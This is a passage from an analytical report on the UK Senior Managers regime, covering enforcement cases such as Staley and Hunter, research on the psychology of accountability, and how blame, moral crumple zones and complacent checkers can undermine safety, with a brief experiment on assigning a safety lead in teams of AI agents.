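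This was an unassigned responsibility, the first weakness that Sommerville's responsibility modelling is meant to identify. Hunter was also the bank's chief risk officer when it entered the first two sets of deals, so he had to challenge transactions he had helped to negotiate. He had written a policy requiring GFG's requests to go to the board, but he did not forward most of them.

Hunter was responsible for the gap because apportioning work was part of his job. The PRA said it expected more of a chief executive than of other senior managers, and it took into account that he had recently been both chief risk officer and chief executive at another bank. The standard of reasonable steps therefore depends partly on the person, and an experienced manager has less excuse for missing a familiar risk.

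Missing records also counted against him. Wyelands had no policy for keeping business messages, including those on WhatsApp, and could not provide some that might have been relevant to the investigation. Since the regulator has the burden of proof, a manager could benefit from such gaps. The PRA responded by treating the lack of a record-keeping policy as a breach in itself. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* advises managers to document the steps they take, including when they challenge colleagues.

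### Jes Staley and failures of candour

The best-known case is that of Jes Staley, who was chief executive of Barclays when the FCA asked the bank about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In October 2019 Staley approved a letter to the FCA stating that he and Epstein did not have a close relationship and that their contact had ended well before he joined Barclays.

Emails showed otherwise. According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, and the two were in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment. In 2023, the FCA decided to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in finance. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal, the court that hears challenges to the FCA's decisions.

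In June 2025 the tribunal found that Staley had acted recklessly and without integrity. It upheld the ban and reduced the fine to about £1.1 million, because Barclays had since stopped him from receiving deferred shares. He did not seek permission to appeal, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) put the penalty into effect that July.

Carlos Fuenmayor's case is also about candour. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* reports that in April 2026 the FCA decided to fine Fuenmayor, the chief executive of BancTrust, £99,600 for not telling the regulator about an American suspension and about Venezuela's freezing of his bank accounts. The case is not over, because he has referred the decision to the tribunal.

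A regulator can prove a lack of candour more easily than poor oversight, because it can compare what a manager wrote with what they knew. To prove poor oversight, it has to work out what a competent manager would have done with the same information, and the accused manager can usually produce minutes, reports and advisers to show that they did something.

### The number of cases

JD Supra (2024) counted Hunter's as only the third successful case against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. Adding later published cases brings the total to at least five penalties on four people:

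| Senior manager | Firm | Year concluded | Main failure | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley | Barclays | 2018 | How he responded to a whistleblower's letter | £642,430 |
| Carlos Abarca | TSB | 2023 | Oversight | £81,620 |
| Iain Hunter | Wyelands | 2024 | Oversight | £118,808 |
| Kristo Käärmann | Wise | 2024 | Candour, about a personal tax penalty | £350,000 |
| Jes Staley | Barclays | 2025 | Candour | £1,107,307 |

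Hunter's case also involved candour, since he had made statements to the PRA without checking them properly. The PRA penalised another Wyelands director, Hambro, but the table omits him because he was a non-executive whose post did not need approval as a senior management function.

The total may be slightly too low. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom of information request in late 2024, gives the results of 30 investigations into senior managers closed since January 2022. Two led to a fine or public censure, and 28 led to no formal action. Of the 23 investigations still open, three were mainly about senior manager failings and three about systems and controls. Eleven were about honesty and integrity, non-disclosure or misleading statements. The mix of oversight and honesty cases may therefore not change much soon.

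### Fines beside pay

The PRA bases a fine on the manager's annual income, then adjusts it for seriousness, deterrence and early settlement. Abarca earned £777,357 in the relevant year. The PRA set his fine at 15% of that and cut it by 30% because he settled early, which left about five and a half weeks' pay. Hunter earned £432,032. The PRA set his fine at 25% of that and raised it by a tenth for deterrence. He settled too late for a discount, so he paid about 14 weeks' pay.

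The firms' penalties were far larger. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, according to Credit Connect's *Former TSB Executive fined over Senior Manager conduct rule breach* (2023), about 600 times what Abarca paid. City AM's *Former boss of Gupta-linked Wyelands Bank fined over breaches* reports that the PRA would have fined Wyelands more than £8.5 million if the bank had not been winding down. The gap is not unfair in itself, because a bank has far more money than its executives. But a bank's fine falls mainly on its shareholders, so the size of the personal penalty matters.

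Other consequences can be much worse for an executive than the fine. Hunter undertook not to work in regulated finance again. Staley lost bonuses and shares that Barclays valued at £17.8 million, about 16 times his 2025 fine. An employer may therefore deter misconduct more strongly than the regulator does by withholding deferred pay, although it may be reluctant to withhold pay from an executive who is still in charge.

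The FCA wants to be able to impose larger fines on individuals. *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals* (Umesh, 2026) links the proposal to tribunal decisions that reduced the regulator's penalties, including Staley's. In the year to March 2026, the FCA fined 18 individuals (not only senior managers) a total of £7.0 million and seven firms a total of £122.0 million, according to its *Enforcement data*.

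Larger fines would not help much if regulators rarely imposed them. If an investigated manager has a two in 30 chance of a penalty, and the penalty is between 10% and 28% of a year's pay, the expected fine is between about 0.7% and 1.8% of a year's pay. This estimate is rough because it combines the chance of a penalty in the FCA's cases with the size of the PRA's fines. But it suggests that if the regime deters managers, it does so mostly through something other than fines.

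### Weak enforcement or successful deterrence

A low number of penalties could mean that regulators are failing to catch managers who fall short, or that managers are behaving well because they fear being caught. Latham & Watkins report that the regulators consider the regime more successful as a deterrent than as a source of penalties. Rundle (2021), in *The SMCR, five years on*, observed that the expected kind of enforcement case had not yet appeared, but that many managers had found their clearer responsibilities sobering.

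In comments carried by Financial Reporter's *FCA secures just one enforcement action under SMCR* in 2020, the consultancy Bovill argued that the low number of enforcement actions was not a sign of deterrence, because the FCA was closing so many cases without action. The number of investigations supports this argument. The FCA opened 37 under the regime between 2016 and September 2020, and another 23 into senior managers in 2022 and 2023, whereas deterrence alone should have left it with few cases worth opening.

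The FCA may have picked its cases badly, so those figures do not show that dozens of guilty managers escaped. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, told a House of Lords committee that it had investigated "pretty much every case that comes in the door" (HSF Kramer, 2024). Many of those cases may have had little evidence behind them. The FCA then became more selective and opened only one investigation into a senior manager in the first ten months of 2024. According to Ashurst, it opened seven more between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them into chief executives.

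The fines on firms are another reason to doubt that deterrence explains everything. The FCA fined 23 firms in the two years to March 2026. Where a fined firm is covered by the regime, the regulator has normally already established a breach, and a named manager should have been responsible for the area. Some of those managers will have taken reasonable steps, and some of the breaches may be old. Even so, it is surprising that none of the FCA's concluded cases resembles Abarca's or Hunter's. Weak enforcement of the oversight duty seems to explain at least part of this.

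Fear of an investigation may deter managers even when a fine is unlikely. Investigations that the FCA closed in 2023/24 had lasted 42 months on average, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA enforcement an end of term report* (2025), and a manager under investigation may struggle to find another job. But an investigation is just as long and unpleasant for a manager who has done nothing wrong. If managers fear investigation most, the regime works more like strict liability than its legal test suggests, and they have a reason to avoid risky posts as well as to take care in them.

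## Whether named accountability changes behaviour

Fines on senior managers are small and rare, so if the SMCR changes how managers behave, it probably does so mainly because they expect to have to explain themselves. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on the effects of that expectation, mostly on small decisions in artificial settings. Studies of real executives have mostly relied on the executives' own reports of whether they behave better.

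### When having to explain improves judgement

The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Julie Beck of The Atlantic that accountability nearly always influences how people make decisions, but not always for the better. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability was most likely to improve judgement when people knew about it before they made up their minds, when they had to justify how they decided, and when they did not know their audience's views.

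Suppose Priya has to decide whether a chemical plant is ready to restart, and then explain her decision to an inspector. If she does not know what the inspector thinks, she can best prepare by looking for every objection the inspector might raise. If she knows that the inspector wants the plant running, she can agree without looking for objections. If she has already announced the restart, she will probably look for reasons why she was right.

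In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers list experiments in which accountability made people's probability estimates more accurate and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. In other experiments they list, it made people more defensive, more easily distracted by weak evidence, or more willing to keep investing in a failing project.

The overall record is fairly encouraging. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review of 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, found that accountability had many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour. The reviewers warned that these results do not always carry over to public administration, and the same caution seems to apply to banks.

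Most of this research compares accountable people with unaccountable ones. A bank's board is already accountable as a group, so the more important question for a bank is whether individual accountability adds anything. A Dutch experiment with 140 students, published in 1991, tested this in groups facing a decision they would rather avoid. Individual accountability reduced groupthink, the tendency of a group to agree without proper argument, more than collective accountability did, though collective accountability was better than none. Accountable groups also found it harder to agree and made less risky decisions.

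### Judging the process or the result

In experiments, people have tended to do better when held accountable for their process than when held accountable for the result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes studies in which people who had to justify their process searched for information more thoroughly and were less likely to keep putting money into failing projects. One explanation is that people think more clearly when they know that a defensible procedure will protect them from blame. Another is that demanding good results gives people no guidance on how to get them.

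In one set of experiments, accountability for results made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at tasks where they had to judge many features together. Safety decisions can involve both analytical tasks, such as checking that a supplier has finished its tests, and broader judgements, such as deciding whether several small warnings add up to a serious problem.

Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results apply to real organisations. Most participants did not know which procedures their evaluators would approve of, so they had to find one they could defend to anybody. Companies usually have approved procedures, and an employee who follows a bad one can still avoid criticism. The experimenters may also have treated the groups differently. Participants accountable for their process usually got an interview, which may have made them feel respected, while many of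 those accountable for results got only a grade or a bonus.

An experiment reported in *Do the Right Thing* (1999) supports the first of these doubts. Account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate.

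The SMCR meets most of the conditions for improving judgement. Senior managers know from the start that they may have to account for a decision, and the reasonable-steps test is based on how they made it. But they can often predict what the regulator wants to hear, because it publishes its expectations and law firms explain them. Investigations also tend to follow a failure, so managers may feel they are answering for the result, regardless of the legal test.

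### Better judgement or more caution

Tetlock and Mellers distinguish between accountability that makes people better at telling danger from safety and accountability that only makes them readier to treat things as dangerous. In their example, analysts are equally good at recognising signs that a country is building nuclear weapons, but need different amounts of evidence before raising the alarm.

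The same thing could happen with a manager who reviews products before launch. Suppose the manager gives each product a danger score and stops every product that scores above 1. Safe products score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

| Manager | Dangerous products stopped | Safe products stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original, stops anything above 1 | 84% | 16% |
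| More cautious, stops anything above 0 | 98% | 50% |
| Better informed, so that dangerous products score 3 on average, and stops anything above 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

The cautious manager stops the largest number of dangerous products, but also half of the safe ones. The better-informed manager stops more dangerous products and fewer safe ones than the original manager. More caution may still be worthwhile, particularly if managers were reckless before or a single disaster would be terrible. But a study that counts only avoided dangers cannot show whether managers became more cautious or better informed, and neither can a survey of whether they are taking more care.

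### Executives in Australia

The most detailed academic evidence about a real regime concerns Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR), which began with the largest banks in 2018 and preceded the Financial Accountability Regime. In *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023), Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh combined a survey with 41 interviews of accountable executives and people who reported to them, at 15 organisations. They concluded that BEAR made senior executives feel more accountable, and that this led them to manage risks more actively and carefully.

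The interviews were confidential, and Sheedy has described the participants as executives in risk, compliance and assurance. They are well placed to notice whether a business head has started asking harder questions, but they may also be inclined to approve of BEAR because it gives their work more weight.

In early findings from the research, Sheedy reported that executives and directors registered as accountable persons felt the most accountable. This is consistent with registration having an effect, but registered people are also the most senior and might have felt the most scrutinised anyway. Feeling more accountable was not associated with excessive stress. Stress was higher where executives saw a gap between their organisation's professed culture and its actual culture.

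The Australian regulator had not yet taken any enforcement action under BEAR when Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh described the research in *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* in 2021. If the executives really had become more careful, they did so without seeing the regulator punish anyone. BEAR relies mainly on boards to hold executives to account, and Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh thought boards seemed willing to do so. They cited Westpac, whose chief executive and chairman had left after a money-laundering scandal.

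However, they also faced pressures other than BEAR. A royal commission into misconduct in Australian finance was holding public hearings when the regime started, and executives had to answer for their firms' failings on live broadcasts. Large investors were also demanding that boards hold executives accountable. An interviewee can honestly report that managers are more careful but be wrong about which pressure caused the change.

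### Surveys of British banks and insurers

In early 2020 the PRA sent a survey to 140 of the banks and insurers it regulates, and 120 replied. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) gives the results:

- 94% of senior managers thought that the regime had brought about a meaningful improvement in behaviour in the industry.
- 83% saw an improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, while 14% saw no change.
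- 94% of firms said that it had improved handovers between staff, but only 47% said that it had improved their whistleblowing procedures.
- Half of the firms thought that the industry had become more averse to risk.
- 83% of firms did not find senior posts harder to fill because of the regime.

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the sample covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. The sample size is not a serious problem by itself, because a random sample of 117 senior managers, the number who answered the question about behaviour, would put the true figure within about four percentage points of 94%. A much bigger problem is that firms were telling their own regulator what they thought of its rules, and the PRA itself advised caution for this reason. Everyone Reid interviewed asked to remain anonymous because the subject was so sensitive.

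The more specific answers deserve more trust. A manager who wants to please the regulator can easily agree that behaviour has improved, but has less reason to say that handovers improved and whistleblowing did not. One would also expect better handovers under a regime that makes each manager's responsibilities explicit. They could prevent accidents, because a new manager would know which safety checks were unfinished.

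The rise in risk aversion is harder to interpret. Many firms also said their decisions had improved because people paid more attention to who was responsible. But some blamed part of the extra caution on uncertainty about how much they needed to document, which suggests some managers were protecting themselves rather than their customers.

Some of the PRA's evidence came from employees, who have less reason than managers to overstate how responsibly managers behave. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank staff every year whether senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016, when the regime began, to 66% in 2019. But the survey covered a wider group of staff over time, so some of the rise may reflect a change in who answered.

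About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. In letters sent after important meetings, they increasingly asked firms to name the senior manager who would deal with each major risk. The supervisors are hardly neutral, but the letters show that the regime changed how supervisors worked.

The figures on pay were less favourable. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported cutting the bonus of someone responsible after nearly 400 serious incidents. The PRA could not confirm that the SMCR had increased the number or size of these cuts, because its bonus rules predated the regime. Firms had also reported disciplining a senior manager for breaking a conduct rule only 16 times in about four and a half years, when there were about 7,850 senior management functions.

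Later British evidence covers the regime's burdens better than its benefits. Interviewees in research described by Oxford Law Blogs (2024) did not support reports that candidates were demanding "danger money" to take senior posts. The PRA likewise found that most firms could fill their posts. In *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025), HM Treasury asked how to reduce the regime's burden, so the replies cannot settle whether it improves behaviour.

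Industry influence could bias this evidence in either direction. The PRA drew on its own survey and on work by UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Banks may praise the regime because they want the public to think they have reformed, or exaggerate its costs because they want lighter rules.

### Naming a lead among AI agents

Researchers can rarely randomise which banks have a named manager, but they can do this with teams of AI agents. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five models. In their sepsis task, the safety score was the share of sepsis patients that the team's software detected. In their news task, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation, it was the share of 50 recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

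| Arrangement | Sepsis software | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26 | 1.5 (may be chance) |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 5 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 | 8.5 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (may be chance) | 4 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 | 12 |

In the sepsis task, teams did worse on average than a single agent, and appointing a lead closed that gap. The effect of appointing a lead varied widely between models, from a gain of 79 points with the most capable to a tiny loss with the weakest.

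Having agents check each other's work did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving every coding agent its own reviewer, having the coding agents review each other, and having the managing agent review everything. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Requiring coding agents to report safety concerns to the managing agent, which was responsible for deciding what to do, did not close the gap either. The managing agent could act only on concerns that the coding agents had noticed and passed on, whereas the safety lead had to look for problems and could fix them directly.

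The agents' transcripts support this explanation. Three behaviours (testing the whole system, discovering harm and trying to fix it) statistically accounted for 76% of the lead's gain in the sepsis task. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but not these behaviours, so the 76% figure is weaker evidence than the gain. In the news task, ordinary teams discovered harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task.

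Some of the gain may come from caution rather than skill. Software that treated every patient for sepsis would have a perfect safety score but a very high cost. The researchers used a single agent's compromise between safety and cost as their standard. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of being in a team, but it does not show that the single agent's compromise was right.

Teams of AI agents also wrote consulting proposals, some for dubious clients such as a company trying to get around sanctions. With one older model, teams that had an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command wrote proposals that another AI model scored as more ethical than a single agent's.

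The result applies only partly to people. The agents behaved much like Darley and Latané's students, which may be because language models learn from human writing. But they had no careers or bonuses to protect and no colleagues to face the next day. The safety lead could also effectively rewrite another department's work overnight, which a bank's chief risk officer cannot do. Nobody threatened the lead with a penalty, so the experiment does not test whether personal liability adds anything.

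### Measuring harm

None of these studies of real executives isolates the effect of naming a responsible person on actual harm, such as customers losing money or banks failing. They have no comparison group of similar firms without a regime, and too many other things changed at the same time. After the 2008 crisis, Britain also made banks hold more capital, restricted bonuses and imposed much larger fines on firms.

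The worst failures are also too rare for statistics to show whether a regime reduces them. Suppose that 2% of large banks fail disastrously each year and that a regime halves this to 1%, which would be a large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 2,300 bank-years of data with the regime and another 2,300 without it. With 20 large banks in each group, collecting that data would take 115 years.

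Researchers can learn more from smaller, more common problems, such as customer complaints, late safety checks or breaches of lending limits. The SMCR covered banks from March 2016 but most investment firms and brokers only from December 2019, so researchers could compare how the two groups' records changed between those dates. Insurers would be a less useful comparison, because they had a similar regime for their senior managers during most of that time.

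Even this comparison would be difficult. Complaints about banks were unusually high in those years because customers had until August 2019 to claim compensation for mis-sold payment protection insurance. Comparing recorded misconduct would be no easier. Managers who are personally accountable may look harder for misconduct and report more of what they find, so a successful regime could make a bank's record look worse for several years.

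## How naming one person can make safety worse

Personal accountability gives a manager a reason to look for problems, but it can also lead people to hide them. The named person may lack the power to fix anything, or may spend their time preparing to defend themselves. Their colleagues may stop looking for faults because that is now someone else's job.

### Blame ends the inquiry

After an accident, an action that nobody questioned before can look obviously wrong. RoSPA, a British accident prevention charity, gives the example of workers who cut across a vehicle route hundreds of times without harm. Their managers might even have rewarded them for saving time. Once there is an accident, people treat the shortcut as the cause, and investigators may never ask why workers kept taking it.

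Leveson objects that this leaves the danger in place. In *Questioning the Foundations of Traditional Safety Engineering*, a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that changing people's working conditions reduces their mistakes much more than rewards and punishments do. Operators often have to depart from written procedures because the real system differs from the one its designers imagined. Managers think operators are doing their job when this works but blame them when it fails, even if the operators' beliefs about the system were reasonable.

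Health investigators seem to have the same habit. In *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, Lea (2025) reviewed earlier research and found that their recommendations tended to focus more on individuals' behaviour than on underlying weaknesses in the system.

Blame also affects what people are willing to report. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in his book *Just Culture* that people who expect punishment give defensive accounts, so their organisation learns less. In 2015 a British jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, of manslaughter after a six-year-old boy in her care died of sepsis. She had been covering for absent colleagues on a day when a computer failure delayed test results. The jury never saw her written reflections on her mistakes, but many doctors believed that prosecutors had used them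 against her, and this belief made other doctors wary of writing honestly about their own errors. A commentary on the BMJ's website argued that mixing learning with punishment had made the atmosphere more fearful, and noted that only 45% of NHS staff thought their organisation treated people fairly after a safety incident.

The best reply is just culture, the practice of not punishing honest error, so that people report it, while still punishing gross negligence and wilful violation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes this law in aviation. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others must report significant risks within 72 hours, and in return they get three main protections:

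- Their employer must not penalise them because of what they reported.
- Authorities must not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only from a report, unless national criminal law requires it.
- Nobody may use a report against the reporter in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.

People mentioned in a report get the same protections. But the protections don't cover anyone who broke the rules wilfully, or who showed "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional care. Britain kept these exceptions in its own version of the article, *Protection of the information source*.

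The regulation's preamble adds that someone who had a duty to report an incident and deliberately did not report it should lose protection. This rightly makes silence riskier than admitting a mistake.

Dekker's main criticism of just culture is that the line between honest error and gross negligence is a matter of judgement, so who draws it matters a great deal. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring employers to consult staff representatives about their internal rules and each country to have a body that hears complaints from staff. But prosecutors can still apply national criminal law, and injured people can still sue. A pilot deciding whether to report a bad mistake cannot be sure whether it will be judged an honest error or gross negligence.

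### Answerable without the power to act

A regime can also name somebody who could not have prevented the harm. Elish (2019) describes how this happens in automated systems in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built it.

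One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Managers had known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging, but chose not to shut down the reactor. When workers tried to clear it, they accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. A relief valve then stuck open and let more water escape. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and the indirect reading was wrong, so the operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but the designers and managers had controlled the conditions that made those mistakes likely.

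Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and press reports blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the case before it became widely known. Elish thinks moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident, which is a reason not to name a culprit in the first few days.

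Elish writes about operators, but many corporate security chiefs fear they are in the same position. They answer for a company's defences against hackers, while other executives set the budget for those defences. Two American cases increased this fear.

Joseph Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating an earlier data breach. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), hackers broke in again in October 2016 by a similar method and took the names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Uber paid them $100,000 and had them sign an agreement, which Sullivan helped to draft, that described the theft as security research. Nobody at Uber told the FTC, and Sullivan later gave a new chief executive a false account of the breach.

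In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a crime. His sentence was three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The appeal court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The US Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June shows that the court declined to take the case, ending his appeal.

Sullivan is a poor example of a powerless scapegoat. The jury convicted him for covering up the breach, not for failing to prevent it. At his sentencing, he said his voice was heard inside the company and he should have fought for transparency (The Record, *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*).

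The better complaint is that Sullivan was the only executive charged. Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, knew about the breach, and the judge called him "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan". Prosecutors never charged Kalanick, so no court has tested that remark. They gave immunity to Craig Clark, an Uber lawyer who also knew, and he testified against Sullivan, according to Fortune (2022).

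The case against Timothy Brown of SolarWinds was much weaker. In 2020 hackers, probably from Russian intelligence, hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds software that thousands of organisations used. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and Brown for misleading investors about the company's security. The SEC had never brought a cybersecurity case against a security chief before.

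The SEC had some reason to pick Brown. Jenner & Block's *The SEC Charges SolarWinds and Its CISO with Fraud* explains that he had signed internal statements vouching for the company's controls, and that the SEC alleged he knew of serious weaknesses. But the host of The CyberWire's *CISO Perspectives (Pro) 6.3.24* (2024), a former security chief, was outraged that the SEC had passed over the board, the chief executive and the finance chief. Brown got the title of chief information security officer only after the company disclosed the attack.

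*SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) reports that a judge threw out most of the case in July 2024, leaving only claims about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC later acknowledged that SolarWinds had followed several of the practices in that statement, including its rules on passwords. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims, and it cannot bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as discretionary and says it does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. No court decided whether Brown was at fault or how much power he had to improve the company's security.

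The solution is to name whoever controls the money and can stop the work, as aviation does. When that is impractical, the named person can pass risks up to somebody with the money, as British military duty holders do. If a security chief asks for £2 million to fix a serious flaw and the finance chief refuses, a record of the refusal makes the finance chief answerable for leaving the flaw unfixed.

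### Paperwork and empty posts

A record like that is useful because it leads to a decision, but managers also produce records whose main purpose is to protect themselves. Suppose a manager has one free week before a launch that has a 4% chance of causing an accident. If there is an accident, the regulator has a 50% chance of finding the manager at fault. The manager can use the week in two ways:

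- More testing would cut the chance of an accident to 2%. The chance of an accident for which the regulator blames the manager would be 2% × 50%, or 1%.
- Writing a long memo about the precautions already taken would leave the chance of an accident at 4% but cut the chance of blame after one to 10%. The combined chance would be 4% × 10%, or 0.4%.

A manager who cares only about avoiding blame will write the memo, even though an accident is then twice as likely.

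Defensive managers may also discourage candid writing. At a security conference in 2026, Brown said the SEC had gone through SolarWinds' emails and chat messages and treated jokes between colleagues as evidence. TechTarget's *Watch your words* reports that he and a fellow speaker advised companies to set policies on what staff write, monitor their messages, penalise those who break the rules and offer anonymous reporting. This advice makes sense for a company that has just been through a lawsuit, but the policies and monitoring would make an analyst less likely to write "our security sucks", which may be the most useful information a manager gets that week.

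Some people may avoid the job altogether. Quartz reported that industry leaders worried a prison sentence for Sullivan would discourage people from becoming security officers. Before sentencing him, the judge received 186 letters, some from security chiefs who feared prison if they made similar choices. The judge was "not sure that they understand what the facts are", since the case was about concealment. But as with the British doctors, a mistaken belief about a case can deter people as much as an accurate one. The people most likely to stay away have other good offers, and they may well include the best candidates.

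There is little evidence of an exodus, however. Most British banks and insurers told the PRA that the SMCR had not made senior posts harder to fill. Sullivan's lawyer told the court that the prosecution had pushed companies towards disclosing breaches in doubtful cases. He was arguing for a light sentence, so his claim should be treated with some caution, but punishing one cover-up could plausibly deter others.

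Regulators can make defensive paperwork less useful by checking whether real work backs it. In the example above, if the memo doesn't change the chance of blame, a manager who writes it instead of testing has a 2% chance of having an accident and being blamed for it, so testing becomes the better choice. The PRA took roughly this approach to the supplier's letter that Carlos Abarca relied on at TSB.

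### Everyone else stops checking

Naming one person can also weaken other people's checks. Suppose three people check a product for faults, and each catches half of them. If they work independently, all three miss 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the faults, so together they catch 87.5%. But if each relaxes because the others are checking too, and catches only 30%, together they catch 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

A single owner who catches 80% would do better than the three relaxed checkers but worse than three attentive ones. The best arrangement is to add the owner to the three attentive checkers. The three checkers all miss a fault 12.5% of the time and the owner misses 20%, so the chance that all four miss it is 0.125 × 0.2, or 2.5%, and together they catch 97.5%.

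These percentages are illustrative, and the multiplication assumes that people miss faults independently of one another, which is often false. Everyone in the control room at Three Mile Island depended on the same misleading reading of the water level, so more operators would probably not have helped. The last column of the table shows the results if one fault in ten is invisible to everybody, while each person still catches the same share of all faults as before.

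| Who is checking | Faults caught if the checks are independent | Faults caught if one in ten is invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| Three attentive checkers, 50% each | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Three relaxed checkers, 30% each | 65.7% | 63.3% |
| One owner, 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Owner and three attentive checkers | 97.5% | 89.1% |
| Owner and three relaxed checkers | 93.1% | 87.0% |

With the shared blind spot, the owner and three attentive checkers miss about 11% of faults, more than four times as many as before. Adding more people with the same blind spot could never raise the share of faults caught above 90%. One person who runs a different test or talks to different staff might help more than several extra readers of the same report.

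In the table, when checks are independent, an owner and three relaxed checkers still do better than three attentive checkers without an owner. But if each checker's rate falls below about 14.5%, the company would have been safer without the owner.

It is hard to say how often checkers relax that much, but two cases show how it could happen. The TSB board's papers did not include the letter on which Abarca's assurance was based. At Uber, Sullivan falsely told other employees that the general counsel knew about the hackers. Anyone who believed him had less reason to raise the matter themselves.

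### One owner and several people who can object

The calculation suggests that a regime should give each decision one owner, ensure that several other people can object to it, and protect those who do.

The decision needs a single owner because people who share it can each leave it to the others. But the owner will miss things, so other people need to keep looking. Each of them should have a particular thing to check, or they too will leave the work to each other. SUBSAFE similarly gives separate decisions to separate groups.

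Objectors need more power to stop something than to start it. Leveson discusses research on aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. The sailor does not need to understand the whole operation, because sending the aircraft round again is nearly always safe. No sailor can order a landing that someone else has stopped. Leveson warns that this works only when stopping is safe. At busy city airports, pilots who abandoned a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Similarly, blocking a software update could leave customers exposed to the flaw it was meant to fix.

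Giving every objector a permanent veto would block too many safe products. If four people each wrongly object to 5% of safe products, independently of one another, at least one will object to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, of them. It would be better for an objection to pause the decision until the owner has answered it in writing. An objector who still has a serious concern should be able to take it to someone who does not report to the owner.

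The owner also has to take objections seriously. The 97.5% figure holds only if somebody fixes every fault that anyone finds. If the owner dismisses half of the faults that only the checkers noticed, the figure falls to about 89%. The owner should therefore be accountable for how they respond to warnings as well as for the final decision.

Protection matters because an objector often has more to lose than to gain. A junior engineer who delays a launch may annoy everyone who worked on it, and if the engineer is right, nobody will see the accident that the delay prevented. The aviation regulation's ban on penalising people for their reports is a good model. The EU's whistleblower directive (European Union, 2019) cites it and extends protection to people who report breaches of EU law in many other fields.

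### Learning while a regulator looks for someone to punish

Investigators need people to describe their mistakes freely. Protecting staff may not achieve this if a regulator can still use their words to punish them or their boss. ESReDA (2015), a European association of safety researchers, lists the conflict between learning and fear of liability among the barriers to learning from accidents.

Brown's experience supports the objection. He said he had at first naively believed that somebody was looking for the truth. He tried to explain to SEC staff how software engineering worked, and they accused him of collusion. By his account, an internal audit had found five misconfigured access controls and 30,000 correct ones, and the SEC presented the five as a systemic problem. He is not a neutral witness, but other security chiefs could conclude that auditing their own systems is risky. Tannenbaum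 and colleagues report that many companies feared the case would discourage security teams from looking for weaknesses.

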